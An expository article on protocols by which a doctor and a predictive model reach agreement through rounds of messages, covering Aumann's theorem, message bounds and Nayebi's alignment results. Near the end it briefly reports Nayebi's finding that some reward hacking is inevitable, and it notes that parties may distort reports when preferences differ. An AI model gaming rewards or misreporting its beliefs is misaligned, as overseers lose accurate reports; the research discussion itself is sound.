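# How a human and a model reach agreement on decisions by exchanging messages in rounds

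## The human, the model and the decision they must agree on

In an agreement protocol, two parties who know different things about the same question take turns sending short messages until both accept one answer. Economists and computer scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, at first between ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs and update them without error. More recent work pairs a person with a machine-learning model. The standard example, from *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), is a doctor who makes clinical decisions with the help of a model that predicts how patients will fare.

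The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever meet, but the doctor is in the room, and some of what the doctor notices there is never recorded as data. Collina and colleagues mention the way a patient reacts to touch, and Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, add demeanour, mood and smell. Neither side can simply give its evidence to the other. The doctor has no good way to encode a smell as an input, and the model's training data would be of little use to a person. Healthcare laws or contracts may also forbid the transfer. Even a complete transfer might not help. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that the receiver may be unable to turn the other side's raw observations into a correct answer.

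Always following whichever party is more accurate overall can lead to avoidable mistakes, because the less accurate one may still know something the other doesn't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes this point about experts whose own predictions are poor. Suppose the model is right about 90 patients in 100 and the doctor about 70, but the doctor's 70 include 5 of the 10 that the model gets wrong. Always following the model gets those five wrong. It is hard to tell which five they are, but a conversation might do that.

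### The protocol

A case is one patient about whom the human and the model must decide. Collina and colleagues call a case a "day". A round is one message from either of them to the other. Each case runs as follows.

1. The model sees its features of the case, such as laboratory values and images. The human sees a different set, which may overlap with the model's.
2. In round 1 the model forms a forecast, meaning its current estimate of the outcome, and sends a message that depends on that forecast.
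3. In round 2 the human takes the message into account, revises their own forecast and replies. From then on the model speaks in odd rounds and the human in even ones.
4. From round 2 onwards, a stopping rule compares the two parties' latest positions after every message. If they are close enough, the conversation ends and the protocol returns the model's latest message as the joint answer. If not, the next round begins.
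5. Both parties learn the outcome, and the next case arrives.

The features themselves never travel. A forecast may, however, draw on everything its owner has seen so far, including earlier conversations and how those patients turned out. The stopping rule consists of two halves, and each party can check its own half knowing only its own forecast and the messages. With numerical messages and a tolerance of 0.05, reports of 0.62 and 0.58 end the conversation, while 0.62 and 0.40 keep it going. (Anyone who consults the paper will find a small slip in its general listing: for even rounds it returns a model message that does not exist yet. A later listing returns the model's message from the round before.)

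Step 5 requires the outcome to become known, but a doctor who sends a patient home may never learn whether the patient was ill. The protocol as written has no provision for missing outcomes.

### From evidence to action

A party makes two calculations to get from its evidence to its message. One turns a prior, the probability it holds before taking its evidence into account, into a posterior, the probability it holds afterwards. For example, if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, the prior probability that someone has it is 0.1%. Suppose a test catches everyone who is ill but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Among 1,000 people, it flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the posterior after a positive result is 1 in 51, or about 2%. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey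 of 553 primary care practitioners in the United States that asked for this posterior, and the median answer was 95%.

The other calculation turns a forecast into a choice. It needs a utility function, a rule that gives the value of each action under each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the doctor's looks like this:

| Action | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
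| Test further | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Treat | 1 | 0.5 |

The expected utility of an action is the average of its two entries, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. At a forecast of 2%, waiting has an expected utility of 0.98, further testing about 0.90 and treating 0.51. Waiting is therefore the best response, which is the action with the highest expected utility under the current forecast. A doctor who believed the survey's median answer of 95% would treat instead and would expect a utility of 0.975, but the actual expected utility would be 0.51.

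With these values, waiting is best below about 11%, testing is best between about 11% and 67%, and treating is best above about 67%. In medicine, this pattern is called the threshold approach. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes the same three regions and adds that the approach works only if the physician's estimate is reasonably accurate and unbiased.

### What each kind of message costs the human

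Collina and colleagues consider three kinds of message: a single number, a vector of probabilities with one entry for each possible outcome, and an action. The model can produce all three with little effort, but the human cannot.

Experts need time to give even a single probability. In the late 1990s, two oncologists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute had to supply about a thousand probabilities for part of a decision model of oesophageal cancer, and the usual techniques failed. The oncologists found it close to impossible to picture a hundred patients with some rare combination of features, as they were asked to do. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes the method the researchers then designed, which put each question in plain words beside a scale marked with both numbers and verbal expressions. With this method the oncologists gave 150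 to 200 probabilities an hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds, though the researchers spent about ten hours preparing each two-hour interview. The less sure the oncologists were, the more they thought in words. That is awkward for a protocol that relies on numbers, since a second opinion is presumably most useful when the expert is unsure.

The number may also be badly off. Morgan and colleagues found that practitioners overestimated the probability of disease by a factor of 2 to 10, both before and after testing. For a hypothetical patient with signs of pneumonia, the median estimate before any X-ray was 80%, while the evidence supported 25% to 42%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, also found overestimates. Both surveys used written scenarios without the steady feedback on outcomes that step 5 of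 the protocol supplies, so they probably show how a human would estimate at first, not after receiving that feedback.

A vector takes more work to report than a single number. At the oncologists' pace, a vector over ten diagnoses would take three to four minutes per message, in every round. Its entries can also be inconsistent with one another. In *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making*, Cahan, Gilon and colleagues (2003) gave 84 doctors one case of chest pain and asked for the probability of each possible diagnosis. For 65% of the doctors, the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The totals ranged from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%. People make similar errors with sequences of events. In *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*, 78.1% of physicians rated a two-step sequence as more likely to succeed than at least one of its steps, although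 a sequence can't be more likely to succeed than either step.

An action report names only the sender's best response. A doctor has to choose a treatment anyway, so reporting the choice takes almost no extra effort. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Cognitive Errors in the Diagnostic Process*, a draft textbook chapter, suggest that asking clinicians for a decision instead of a probability may also reduce variability and inconsistency. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Interaction Through Agreement Protocols*, the human's reply is even simpler, giving only agreement with the model's recommendation or the direction of the disagreement.

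Action messages omit the strength of the belief behind the choice, which is Shi and colleagues' main complaint about them. Under the table above, a doctor at 70% and a doctor at 99% both report "treat", although one more piece of evidence could change the first doctor's mind and would hardly affect the second's. The model also needs the doctor's utility function to report the best action for the doctor. Collina and colleagues take that function as known, but somebody has to fill in the table before the first case, and people may not find utilities easier to state than probabilities.

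### What a listener can make of a report

A message in any form helps only if the listener can draw the right conclusion from it. Common knowledge and calibration both matter for this.

A fact is common knowledge between two parties when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two parties can both know a fact without it being common knowledge. For example, two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's face but not their own. Both know that at least one of them is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it, because each might be clean, in which case the other would see no mud. A parent now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks who knows their own forehead to be muddy. Neither child answers. When the parent asks again, both do, because each has reasoned that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no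 mud and answered the first time. The announcement made a fact both children already knew into common knowledge, which allowed each to learn from the other's silence.

Messages in the protocol work like the parent's announcement. Both parties see every message, and both know this, so their reports are common knowledge while the features stay private. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns beliefs that are common knowledge in this sense.

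Calibration, in its ordinary sense, means that forecasts match observed frequencies among the cases that received the same forecast. If a forecaster gives each of 40 patients a 0.7 probability of being ill and 28 of them turn out to be ill, the forecasts at 0.7 are calibrated. If only 20 are ill, the forecasts overestimated the number of ill patients by 8. The usual measure of calibration error adds up the absolute sizes of these gaps over all the values that the forecaster used. Computing it requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes.

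Calibrated forecasts may still be uninformative. If 42 of 100 patients are ill, a forecaster who announces 0.42 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, and a doctor with the utilities above would test all 100, for an average utility of about 0.86. A second forecaster says 0.04 for 50 patients, of whom 2 are ill, and 0.8 for the other 50, of whom 40 are ill. These forecasts are also calibrated, but they let the doctor leave the first group alone and treat the second, which raises the average utility to 0.93. Calibration makes a forecast safe to take at face value, but its usefulness depends on the evidence behind it. The protocols of Collina and colleagues rely on a stricter version, conversation calibration, which also takes the other party's last message into account.

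### Why the two might disagree, and what talk can do about it

If the doctor reports "treat" and the model reports "test further", they could have different evidence, different priors or different preferences. The two reports would be the same in all three cases.

Talk can remove a disagreement when it comes from differences in evidence. Suppose the doctor and the model both start from a prior of 50% that the patient is ill, or odds of 1 to 1. The doctor notices a sign that is three times as common among the ill as among the healthy, which raises the doctor's odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. The model has a scan result that is half as common among the ill as among the healthy, which lowers its odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. According to the table, the doctor would treat and the model would test. Once they exchange forecasts, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, because each knows the other's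 prior. If the sign and the scan result are independent of each other among the ill and among the healthy, multiplying the two factors gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and both parties arrive at 60%. The doctor switches to further testing, and neither party has had to describe the sign or send the scan.

This requires a listener who updates correctly, and people often don't. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz gave radiologists an AI system's predictions. On average, the radiologists did no better with the predictions. They gave them too little weight and overlooked the overlap between the AI's information and their own. In the calculation above, if the sign and the scan reflect the same finding, multiplying the two factors counts that finding twice.

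Disagreement that comes from different priors is harder to resolve. Suppose the doctor in the example starts from 20% and the model still starts from 50%, and each knows the other's starting point. They can exchange the strength of their evidence exactly as before, but they end at 27% and 60%. They have nothing left to tell each other about this patient, and their forecasts still differ, although they agree on the action because both forecasts fall in the range where testing is best. The priors may themselves reflect old evidence, from the doctor's career and the model's training data. Sharing that evidence might in principle remove the difference, but neither party can pass it on. *Collaborative Prediction* treats it as implausible that two parties would share the same, perfect prior knowledge. Revealed outcomes can gradually reduce the difference, because over many cases they show whose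 forecasts run too high.

Two parties can agree fully on the facts and still prefer different actions. Suppose the doctor and the model both put the probability of illness at 70%. The doctor values treating a healthy patient at 0.5, but the hospital that built the model worries more about needless treatment and values it at 0.3. Testing scores 0.83 for both. Treating scores 0.85 for the doctor, who therefore prefers it, but only 0.79 for the model, which recommends the test. Learning more about the patient won't remove this difference in values. Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming shared preferences. In the action protocol of Collina and colleagues, both parties use the human's utility function, and *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives everyone the same reward. Without that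 assumption, a party may also gain by distorting its reports, and exchanging messages may then fail to remove even the differences in evidence.

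## Why Bayesians who keep reporting their beliefs come to agree

When the doctor and the model shared a prior of 50%, they agreed after one exchange of forecasts. A single forecast usually reveals less about the evidence behind it than theirs did. But Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem shows that two parties with a common prior can't disagree once their forecasts are common knowledge, even if neither knows what the other has seen. Later results concern how exchanging reports makes the forecasts common knowledge, and how long that takes.

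### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's model has a finite number of states. A state is a full description of the case, including whether the patient is ill, what the doctor noticed and what the scan showed. Exactly one state is true. Each party's evidence divides the states into groups, called cells, and the party learns only which of its cells contains the true state. A party's cells together form its partition. An event, such as illness, is a set of states.

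The theorem has five premises.

1. Both parties have the same prior over the states.
2. Each party's evidence picks out one cell, and the true state is always in it. The evidence may be thin, but it is never false.
3. Each party updates by conditioning. Its forecast for an event is the prior probability of the part of its cell where the event occurs, divided by the prior probability of the whole cell.
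4. The prior, the two partitions and the updating rule are common knowledge.
5. The two forecasts are common knowledge as well.

Under these premises the two forecasts are equal. Aumann's one-sentence statement of the result mentions only the shared prior and the common knowledge of the forecasts. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists further assumptions that the proof uses, including that the shared prior is itself common knowledge and that both parties update it by conditioning.

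The proof is short. Let p be party A's forecast and q party B's. Start with the true state, add every state that either party can't rule out there, then every state that either party couldn't rule out in those states, and continue until nothing new comes in. Call the result C. It consists of whole cells of A's partition, and also of whole cells of B's. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout C, so A's forecast is p in each of A's cells in C. For every such cell K, this means that

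P(event and K) = p × P(K).

The cells don't overlap and together make up C, so adding these equations gives P(event and C) = p × P(C). The same sum over B's cells gives P(event and C) = q × P(C), so p = q.

### A conversation with nine states

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and the patient is ill in states 3 and 4. The model is party A, whose cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. The doctor is party B, whose cells are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. The true state is 1, so the patient is healthy, though neither party knows it.

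The patient is ill in one of the three states in A's cell, so A's forecast is 1/3. The patient is ill in two of the four states in B's cell, so B's forecast is 1/2. Each knows the other's forecast before either sends a message. A knows that B's cell is {1,2,3,4}. B doesn't know whether A's cell is {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but A's forecast is 1/3 in both. They can still disagree because the forecasts aren't common knowledge yet. B can't rule out state 4, and in state 4, A couldn't rule out state 5, where B's forecast would be 0. So B doesn't know that A knows B's forecast.

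Now they take turns.

1. A reports 1/3. In the cell {7,8,9} A would have reported 0, so this rules out states 7, 8 and 9. B had already excluded them, and B's forecast stays at 1/2.
2. B reports 1/2. In state 5 or 6, B would by now have been down to {5,6} and would have reported 0. The report rules out both states. A had already excluded them, and A's forecast stays at 1/3.
3. A reports 1/3 again. In state 4, A would have used B's report to narrow {4,5,6} down to {4} and would now have reported 1. The repeated 1/3 therefore rules out state 4. B's cell shrinks to {1,2,3}, and B's forecast drops to 1/3.
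4. B reports 1/3. This rules out nothing, since B would report it in any of the three remaining states. The forecasts are now equal and common knowledge.

Neither party learned anything about the patient from the first two messages, but the third would have been useless without them. If B had not reported 1/2, A would have repeated 1/3 in state 4 as well. The two muddy children learned from each other's silence in much the same way.

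The parties also don't meet in the middle. A never moves, and B comes all the way over. In other states the same two parties would have had other conversations:

| True state | Reports, starting with A |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/3, 1/2, 1, 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 1/3, 0, 0 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0, 0 |

### Why the exchange has to end

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two parties with a common prior and finite partitions always reach a common forecast in this way. After each report, both parties can list the states that the reports so far haven't ruled out. If a report by A removes no states from this list, A would have made the same report in every listed state. By the sum in Aumann's proof, A's forecast then equals the probability of the event given the whole list. If B's next report also removes no states, B's forecast equals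 that same probability. So the parties agree once two reports in a row remove nothing. With nine states, at most eight reports can remove any, so agreement must come by the eighteenth report.

For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting forecasts for n − 1 steps and then agree. Such cases depend on exact ties. In the nine-state example, B can't identify A's cell from A's first report only because {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} give exactly the same forecast. If the states had slightly different probabilities, each cell would normally have its own forecast, and B could identify the cell from that first report. The 1982 paper therefore calls these cases rare. With probability 1, the exchange takes one step and leads to the forecast that the parties would have reached by pooling their evidence. But this result requires perfectly precise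 reports. A doctor who rounds to the nearest ten per cent will frequently create ties, and the parties may then agree on a worse forecast than pooling would give, which matters for the quality of their joint decisions.

An observer also can't tell from the transcript whether the parties are reasoning well. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that almost any finite sequence of forecasts can come from two perfectly rational parties with a common prior. The one exception is that when a party reports 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one of the paper's examples, the parties appear to agree, reporting 1/4 four times in a row, and then both jump to 3/4.

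The construction works backwards from the end of the conversation. To put a new report before an existing exchange, it adds two states to each of the speaker's cells, one where the event occurs and one where it doesn't, with probabilities that make the speaker report the same number in every cell. The report therefore reveals nothing. The listener would recognise the added states and answer 1 or 0, so any other answer rules them out, and the old conversation proceeds as before. This means a strange exchange between a doctor and a model doesn't prove that either updates badly. Finding that out would require comparing the forecasts with what happened to the patients.

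### How many messages it takes

A bound that grows with the number of states is of little use in medicine, where thirty yes-or-no features already allow about a billion states. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2004) gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states. It applies to approximate agreement, meaning that the two forecasts are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under the shared prior. Parties who take turns reporting their forecasts reach this after at most 1/(δε²) messages, which is 64 if ε and δ are both 0.25, and 1,000 if both are 0.1.

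The proof follows one quantity, the average of a party's squared forecast over all the states, weighted by the prior. This average is low for a party that gives much the same forecast everywhere and high for one that can tell the states apart. When A sends a report, B then knows what the report reveals plus B's own evidence. Over all the states in which A makes a given report, B's new forecast averages out to exactly the number A reported. So the average of A's forecast times B's equals the average of A's forecast squared, and expanding the square gives

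average of (B − A)² = average of B² − average of A².

So the listener's average squared forecast exceeds the speaker's by the average squared gap between their forecasts. Here are the numbers for the nine-state example.

| Forecast | Average square |
|---|---|
| A's, before round 1 | 2/27 |
| B's, after hearing round 1 | 3/27 |
| A's, after hearing round 2 | 4/27 |
| B's, after hearing round 3 | 4/27 |

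The first two messages each add 1/27. The third adds nothing, because once B has heard it, the two forecasts are equal in every state.

As long as the forecasts differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average squared gap is at least δε², so every message raises the average squared forecast by at least that much. Forecasts lie between 0 and 1, so their average square can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Adding more states lets the parties divide their knowledge more finely but doesn't raise this limit. The limit is lower for a yes-or-no outcome. If the prior probability of illness is 10%, the average square starts at 0.01 or more and can't exceed 0.1, which reduces a limit of 1,000 messages to 90.

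Aaronson contrasts this with the usual problem in communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must tell each other to compute something. If each party holds n bits and they want to approximate a randomly chosen function of all 2n bits within 1/10, they must exchange on the order of n bits. Agreeing is easier because the parties can stop when their forecasts match, even if those forecasts are far from the truth.

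The messages can also be very short. In another version of the protocol, both parties track the forecast of an imaginary outsider who shares their prior and hears every message but has no evidence of its own. Each party then reports only whether its own forecast is well above the outsider's, well below it, or close to it. This resembles the human's reply in *Trustworthy Human-AI Interaction Through Agreement Protocols*. The bound is still of order 1/(δε²), but the constant in Aaronson's proof is 3,072, so the bound of 1,000 messages above rises to about three million. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

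For parties who report full forecasts, the dependence on ε is nearly as good as it can be. Aaronson constructs a case where each party holds a long string of random signs and the quantity of interest depends on products of neighbouring signs from the two strings. Each report reveals one sign, which settles the current disagreement but creates another of the same size, so the parties need almost 1/ε² messages. Two short messages would be enough if both parties deliberately added noise to what they sent, with more noise on each successive sign. The paper gives no such case for protocols in general, where the best lower bound Aaronson could prove was of order log(1/ε).

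The averaging step in the proof also has a consequence for ordinary conversation, which Aaronson credits to Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice answers that she puts it at 90%. According to Aaronson, Alice should expect Bob's next forecast to be 90% on average, though most people in her place would hope to move him only to 10 or 15%. The nine-state example shows that this claim is slightly too strong. After reporting 1/3, A knows that B will answer 1/2. B's answer averages 1/3 over all six states in which A would have reported 1/3, since B answers 1/2 in four of them and 0 in two. So a bystander who heard only Alice's number should expect Bob's next forecast to match it on average, while Alice, who knows more than she has reported, may expect something else. The proof needs only the bystander's expectation to bound the number of messages.

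### What the reasoning costs

So far we have assumed that the parties can compute anything instantly. But each forecast is an average over all the states that the messages haven't ruled out, and with 10,000 bits of relevant facts there are initially 2 to the power of 10,000 states. Aaronson therefore asked whether parties with limited computing power could imitate the conversation. He assumed that they can work out the value of interest in any given state and can draw random states from those that either party would consider possible given its initial evidence.

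Before talking, each party builds a tree of samples. The model draws some states that fit its own evidence. For each of these, it draws states that the doctor would consider possible in that state, then states that the model would consider possible in those, and so on, with one level for each message to come. As the conversation proceeds, each party gives more weight to the samples that would have led to the messages it has received. Both parties also add a little random noise to their reports, because otherwise a tiny sampling error could change a report from one value to another and lead the listener to a wrong conclusion. Perfect reasoners who add this noise still agree within 2/(δε²) messages.

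The imitation succeeds only if a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the true state and the transcript, can barely tell the imitators from perfect Bayesians. The number of samples this requires doesn't depend on how much the parties know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), the cube of the original message bound. Even if the forecasts need only be within half the scale of each other half the time (ε = δ = 1/2), the procedure calls its two subroutines more than 2 to the power of 36,864 times, a number with over 11,000 digits.

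Aaronson admits that this isn't practical and gives two reasons to expect better. The first procedure found for a problem is often far slower than later ones, and real parties can probably draw samples that already fit the messages, which would avoid most of the waste. Aaronson conjectured that the 1/(δ³ε⁶) in the exponent could fall to 1/(δε²), or from 512 to 8 in the example. Even so, the paper's conclusion that complexity is no major barrier to agreement is much better supported for communication than for computation, because a doctor can send a handful of messages but nobody has shown that a doctor could do the reasoning between them.

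The parties also need to know each other's partitions, or they couldn't tell what a report rules out. The standard explanation of how they know them is that a state includes the contents of both parties' minds, so anyone who knows the list of states also knows the partitions. But Aaronson points out that if each brain stores n bits, reasoning about all the possible states of both brains would seem to take a brain with more than n bits. He leaves the puzzle open and remarks that only a small part of each brain bears on any one topic.

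### The dispute over the common prior

The nine-state example also shows what happens without a common prior. Suppose B considers states 3 and 4 twice as likely as each of the others, A considers all nine equally likely, and each knows the other's prior. A reports 1/3, B reports 2/3, and A repeats 1/3. These reports rule out the same states as before, so both parties know that the true state is 1, 2 or 3. But B's forecast is then 1/2, because B gives state 3 as much weight as states 1 and 2 together. A keeps reporting 1/3 and B keeps reporting 1/2, even though their forecasts are common knowledge and neither has any evidence left to reveal.

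The problem is worse if B wrongly assumes that A shares B's prior. Under that prior, A's forecast could only be 1/2 or 0, so B would consider A's opening report of 1/3 impossible and have no rule for updating on it.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), describe a common prior as the condition that people would believe the same thing given the same information. The main argument for it is that if two people's upbringings gave them different priors, they had the same prior before those upbringings, so what looks like a difference in priors is really a difference in evidence. Cowen and Hanson trace this back to conception, when only genes are left to explain a difference. Someone who knows that other genes would have given them the opposite opinion may wonder how much to trust their own. Hanson adds that a person should have a "pre-prior", a probability distribution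 over the priors they might have ended up with, and asks why anyone should give their own prior more weight than someone else's.

Aaronson at first expected that people disagree because reaching agreement takes too much communication and computation. After finding that agreement takes few messages, Aaronson instead attributed disagreement to people not sharing a common prior. For instance, five-year-olds at Sunday school seem to be given a prior rather than to be updating a shared one over all possible religions. Nothing in physics, evolutionary biology or neuroscience predicts that people would have a common prior either.

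What would fix the shared prior is an even harder question. Aaronson argues that genes can't, because a prior that covers everything must include the possibility of being an extraterrestrial, and a human and an extraterrestrial who didn't yet know which they were would have no reason to start from different priors. Mathematics might, for example through a rule that simpler sequences of experience are more probable. But simplicity in this sense depends on the programming language used to describe the experiences, and that choice is arbitrary. As for the pre-prior, Alice can calculate what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without having to adopt it. Aaronson concludes only that there may be more than one rational prior, not that all priors are equally rational. The later version of Aaronson's paper no longer lists these speculations in its outline, so they may be best read as a first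 reaction to the result.

The argument from origins is weaker for a doctor and a model than for two people, because it requires that the two once had the same prior. A doctor and a trained network never did, since the network started from a structure and initial numbers that its designers chose. The doctor can still ask Hanson's question of why their own starting point deserves more trust than the model's, and may find a better answer in the model's record on past patients than in any argument about pre-priors.

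Even a common prior may be wrong. The δ in Aaronson's bound is a probability under the shared prior, so the bound gives no guarantee if the true state is one that both parties consider extremely unlikely. The theorem shows only that both parties enter the conversation expecting to agree soon. This is one reason later protocols replace the prior with calibration, which anyone can check against outcomes.

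### Many parties and many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops the assumption of a common prior and asks how much communication a group of humans and AI systems needs to agree on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. The paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* and took its present title that November. Each objective has its own set of states and a function that scores each state from 0 to 1. Each party has its own prior and its own partition of the states, and the partitions are common knowledge. The parties agree when, for every objective, any two of them have expected scores within ε of each other with high probability.

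| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | number of objectives, which Nayebi calls tasks |
| N | number of parties, human or AI |
| D | number of states for one objective (the largest such number in the upper bound, the smallest in the lower bounds) |
| ε | largest gap allowed between two parties' expected scores |
| δ | probability with which agreement may fail |
| ν | prior distance: the sum, over all states, of the differences between two parties' prior probabilities |

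In the version of the nine-state example where B favours states 3 and 4, ν is about 0.28. It is 0 when the priors are the same.

Nayebi proves three lower bounds and one upper bound, all up to constant factors.

| Bound | Applies to | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | every protocol | M N² log(1/ε) bits |
| Lower | protocols that leave the parties' final beliefs closer together than a set fraction of ν | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
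| Lower | protocols that first build a common prior and in which no single bit shifts the odds between two states by more than a fixed factor | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Upper | Nayebi's own algorithm | M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

A lower bound here means that some choice of objectives, evidence and priors requires at least this much communication. Easier cases may need far less. The third bound also assumes that chains of overlapping cells in the starting partitions connect all the states, and that removing any link would break the chain.

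For one objective and two parties, the upper bound is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). The second term is close to what Aaronson found with a common prior. It could probably be smaller, because Aaronson's bound for N parties has δ where Nayebi's proof uses δ², and using δ would reduce the term to M²N⁵/(ε²δ). The new term is D, the number of states, which doesn't appear in Aaronson's bound and is about a billion for a patient with thirty yes-or-no features. It is not clear that every protocol must depend on D, since the only lower bound that contains it covers a restricted class of protocols.

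Nayebi's algorithm handles the objectives one at a time. The parties report their expected scores, passing messages along a network that connects them all, and use the reports to split their cells. After each pass, they check whether a single prior could have produced everyone's current beliefs. Once such a prior exists, they all adopt it and continue as in Aaronson's protocol.

This seems to also require a common prior. The doctor and the model with different priors were still at 27% and 60% when they had no evidence left to share. No single prior that allows for their situation could have produced both forecasts, and no further message can change that. Nayebi's proof assumes that parties who still disagree will soon receive a surprising message, which splits somebody's cell. That is true with a common prior, but with different priors A and B can keep reporting 1/3 and 1/2 without surprising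 each other. They would agree only if at least one of them gave up their prior, and neither the evidence nor the conversation gives them a reason to.

The lower bounds don't depend on this step, and they are the basis for Nayebi's main conclusion, which Nayebi calls a "No-Free-Lunch" principle. The principle is that encoding all human values is intractable, even for ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, so people should choose a small set of objectives they can agree on. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi gave the underlying rule of thumb that what is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative reasoners is best avoided in practice.

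How much the general bound supports this depends on the number of objectives, M, needed to represent human values. The bound is proportional to M, and with five objectives, two parties and an ε of 0.01 it is just about 130 bits, leaving aside the constant. It becomes impractically large only if M is enormous, as in the case Nayebi mentions, where there is a separate objective for nearly every state. We can't tell from the mathematics whether human values are like that or whether a few principles would cover most of them.

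For parties with limited computing power, the time Nayebi's procedure needs grows exponentially with D. Even for two parties who share a prior, with ε and δ both at 1/2, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of subroutine calls the procedure needs has more than ten trillion digits. Aaronson's bound for the same two parties has about 11,000 digits. The bounds differ because the general formula fits the two-party case loosely, and neither shows that agreement has to take that long.

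Nayebi proves one lower bound for procedures that sample this way. If two priors differ only on a very rare state, the parties may need an exponential number of samples to find it. A difference that small would hardly affect an average score, so it wouldn't stop the parties from agreeing by the definition above, but it matters if the rare state is a disaster. Nayebi concludes that in large state spaces some reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what people wanted, is inevitable, and recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

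Neither people nor AI systems are perfect Bayesians who exchange messages without noise. Nayebi studies this ideal case because limited reasoning, noise and strategic behaviour can only make agreement harder. That argument is convincing as long as the goal stays the same, but changing the goal or the setting can make agreement easier. For example, the parties might see the outcomes of many cases and learn from them, which Nayebi's parties never do. The parties also do not always need to agree on full expectations. Nayebi notes that the framework also covers agreement on the best action, if the function for each objective marks which action is optimal.

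## What it means to agree on an action

A doctor and a model choosing a treatment need an action that both can accept, but they don't need equal forecasts. Agreeing on an action could mean four things: they name the same action; they name different actions, but each rates the other's as nearly as good as its own; they hold the same beliefs about the patient; or they have common knowledge of what each would choose.

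### Four kinds of agreement

Collina and colleagues let a conversation about actions end at ε-agreement, which is the loosest of these. Suppose the model has just spoken. Let p_h be the human's latest forecast and b_h the human's best response to it, and let p_m and b_m be the same for the model. U(a, p) is the expected utility of action a under forecast p. The parties are in ε-agreement if both of these hold:

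U(b_m, p_h) ≥ U(b_h, p_h) − ε

U(b_h, p_m) ≥ U(b_m, p_m) − ε

For the two to agree, the human's estimate of the expected loss from taking the model's action must be at most ε, and so must the model's estimate of the expected loss from taking the human's action. Both estimates use the human's utility function.

Under the doctor's utilities in the table of waiting, testing and treating, a doctor who estimates a 70% probability of disease reports "treat", and a model that estimates 60% reports "test further". At 70%, treating has an expected utility of 0.85 and testing 0.83, so the doctor would lose 0.02 by switching to the model's action. At 60%, testing has an expected utility of 0.84 and treating 0.80, so the model would lose 0.04 by switching to the doctor's action. If ε is 0.05, they agree even though they named different actions, because both losses are below ε. If ε is 0.03, the conversation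 continues because the model's loss is too large.

Parties who name the same action are always in ε-agreement, since neither would lose anything by taking the other's action. Parties whose forecasts are similar enough are also in ε-agreement. If their forecasts for a yes-or-no outcome differ by x, neither can lose more than 2x by taking the other's action, because changing a forecast by x changes the expected utility of any action by at most x.

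Naming the same action doesn't require similar beliefs. A doctor at 12% and a model at 66% both report "test further".

Equal beliefs don't make the choices common knowledge. In the nine-state example, the patient is ill in states 3 and 4. Suppose each party can now either bet that the patient is ill, which is worth 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise, or abstain, which is worth 0.4 either way. A party bets when its forecast is above 0.4. In state 7, the model's cell is {7,8,9} and the doctor's is {5,6,7,8}, so both forecasts are 0 and both parties abstain. Each knows that the other abstains, which *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (Koessler, 2000) calls mutual knowledge. But the doctor can't rule out state 5, and in state 5 the model couldn't rule out state 4, where the doctor would bet. So the doctor doesn't know that the model knows the doctor's choice.

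Choices can also be common knowledge while beliefs differ. Suppose the prior probability of illness is 40%, the model's forecast after the scan is either 20% or 60%, and the doctor's forecast after the examination is either 30% or 50%. Testing is the best choice at all four forecasts, so both parties can predict from the start that each will report "test further", and they learn nothing from these reports, however many they exchange. Yet if the model is at 60%, the doctor is at 50% and their evidence is independent given whether the patient is ill, pooling the evidence would give 69%, and they would treat.

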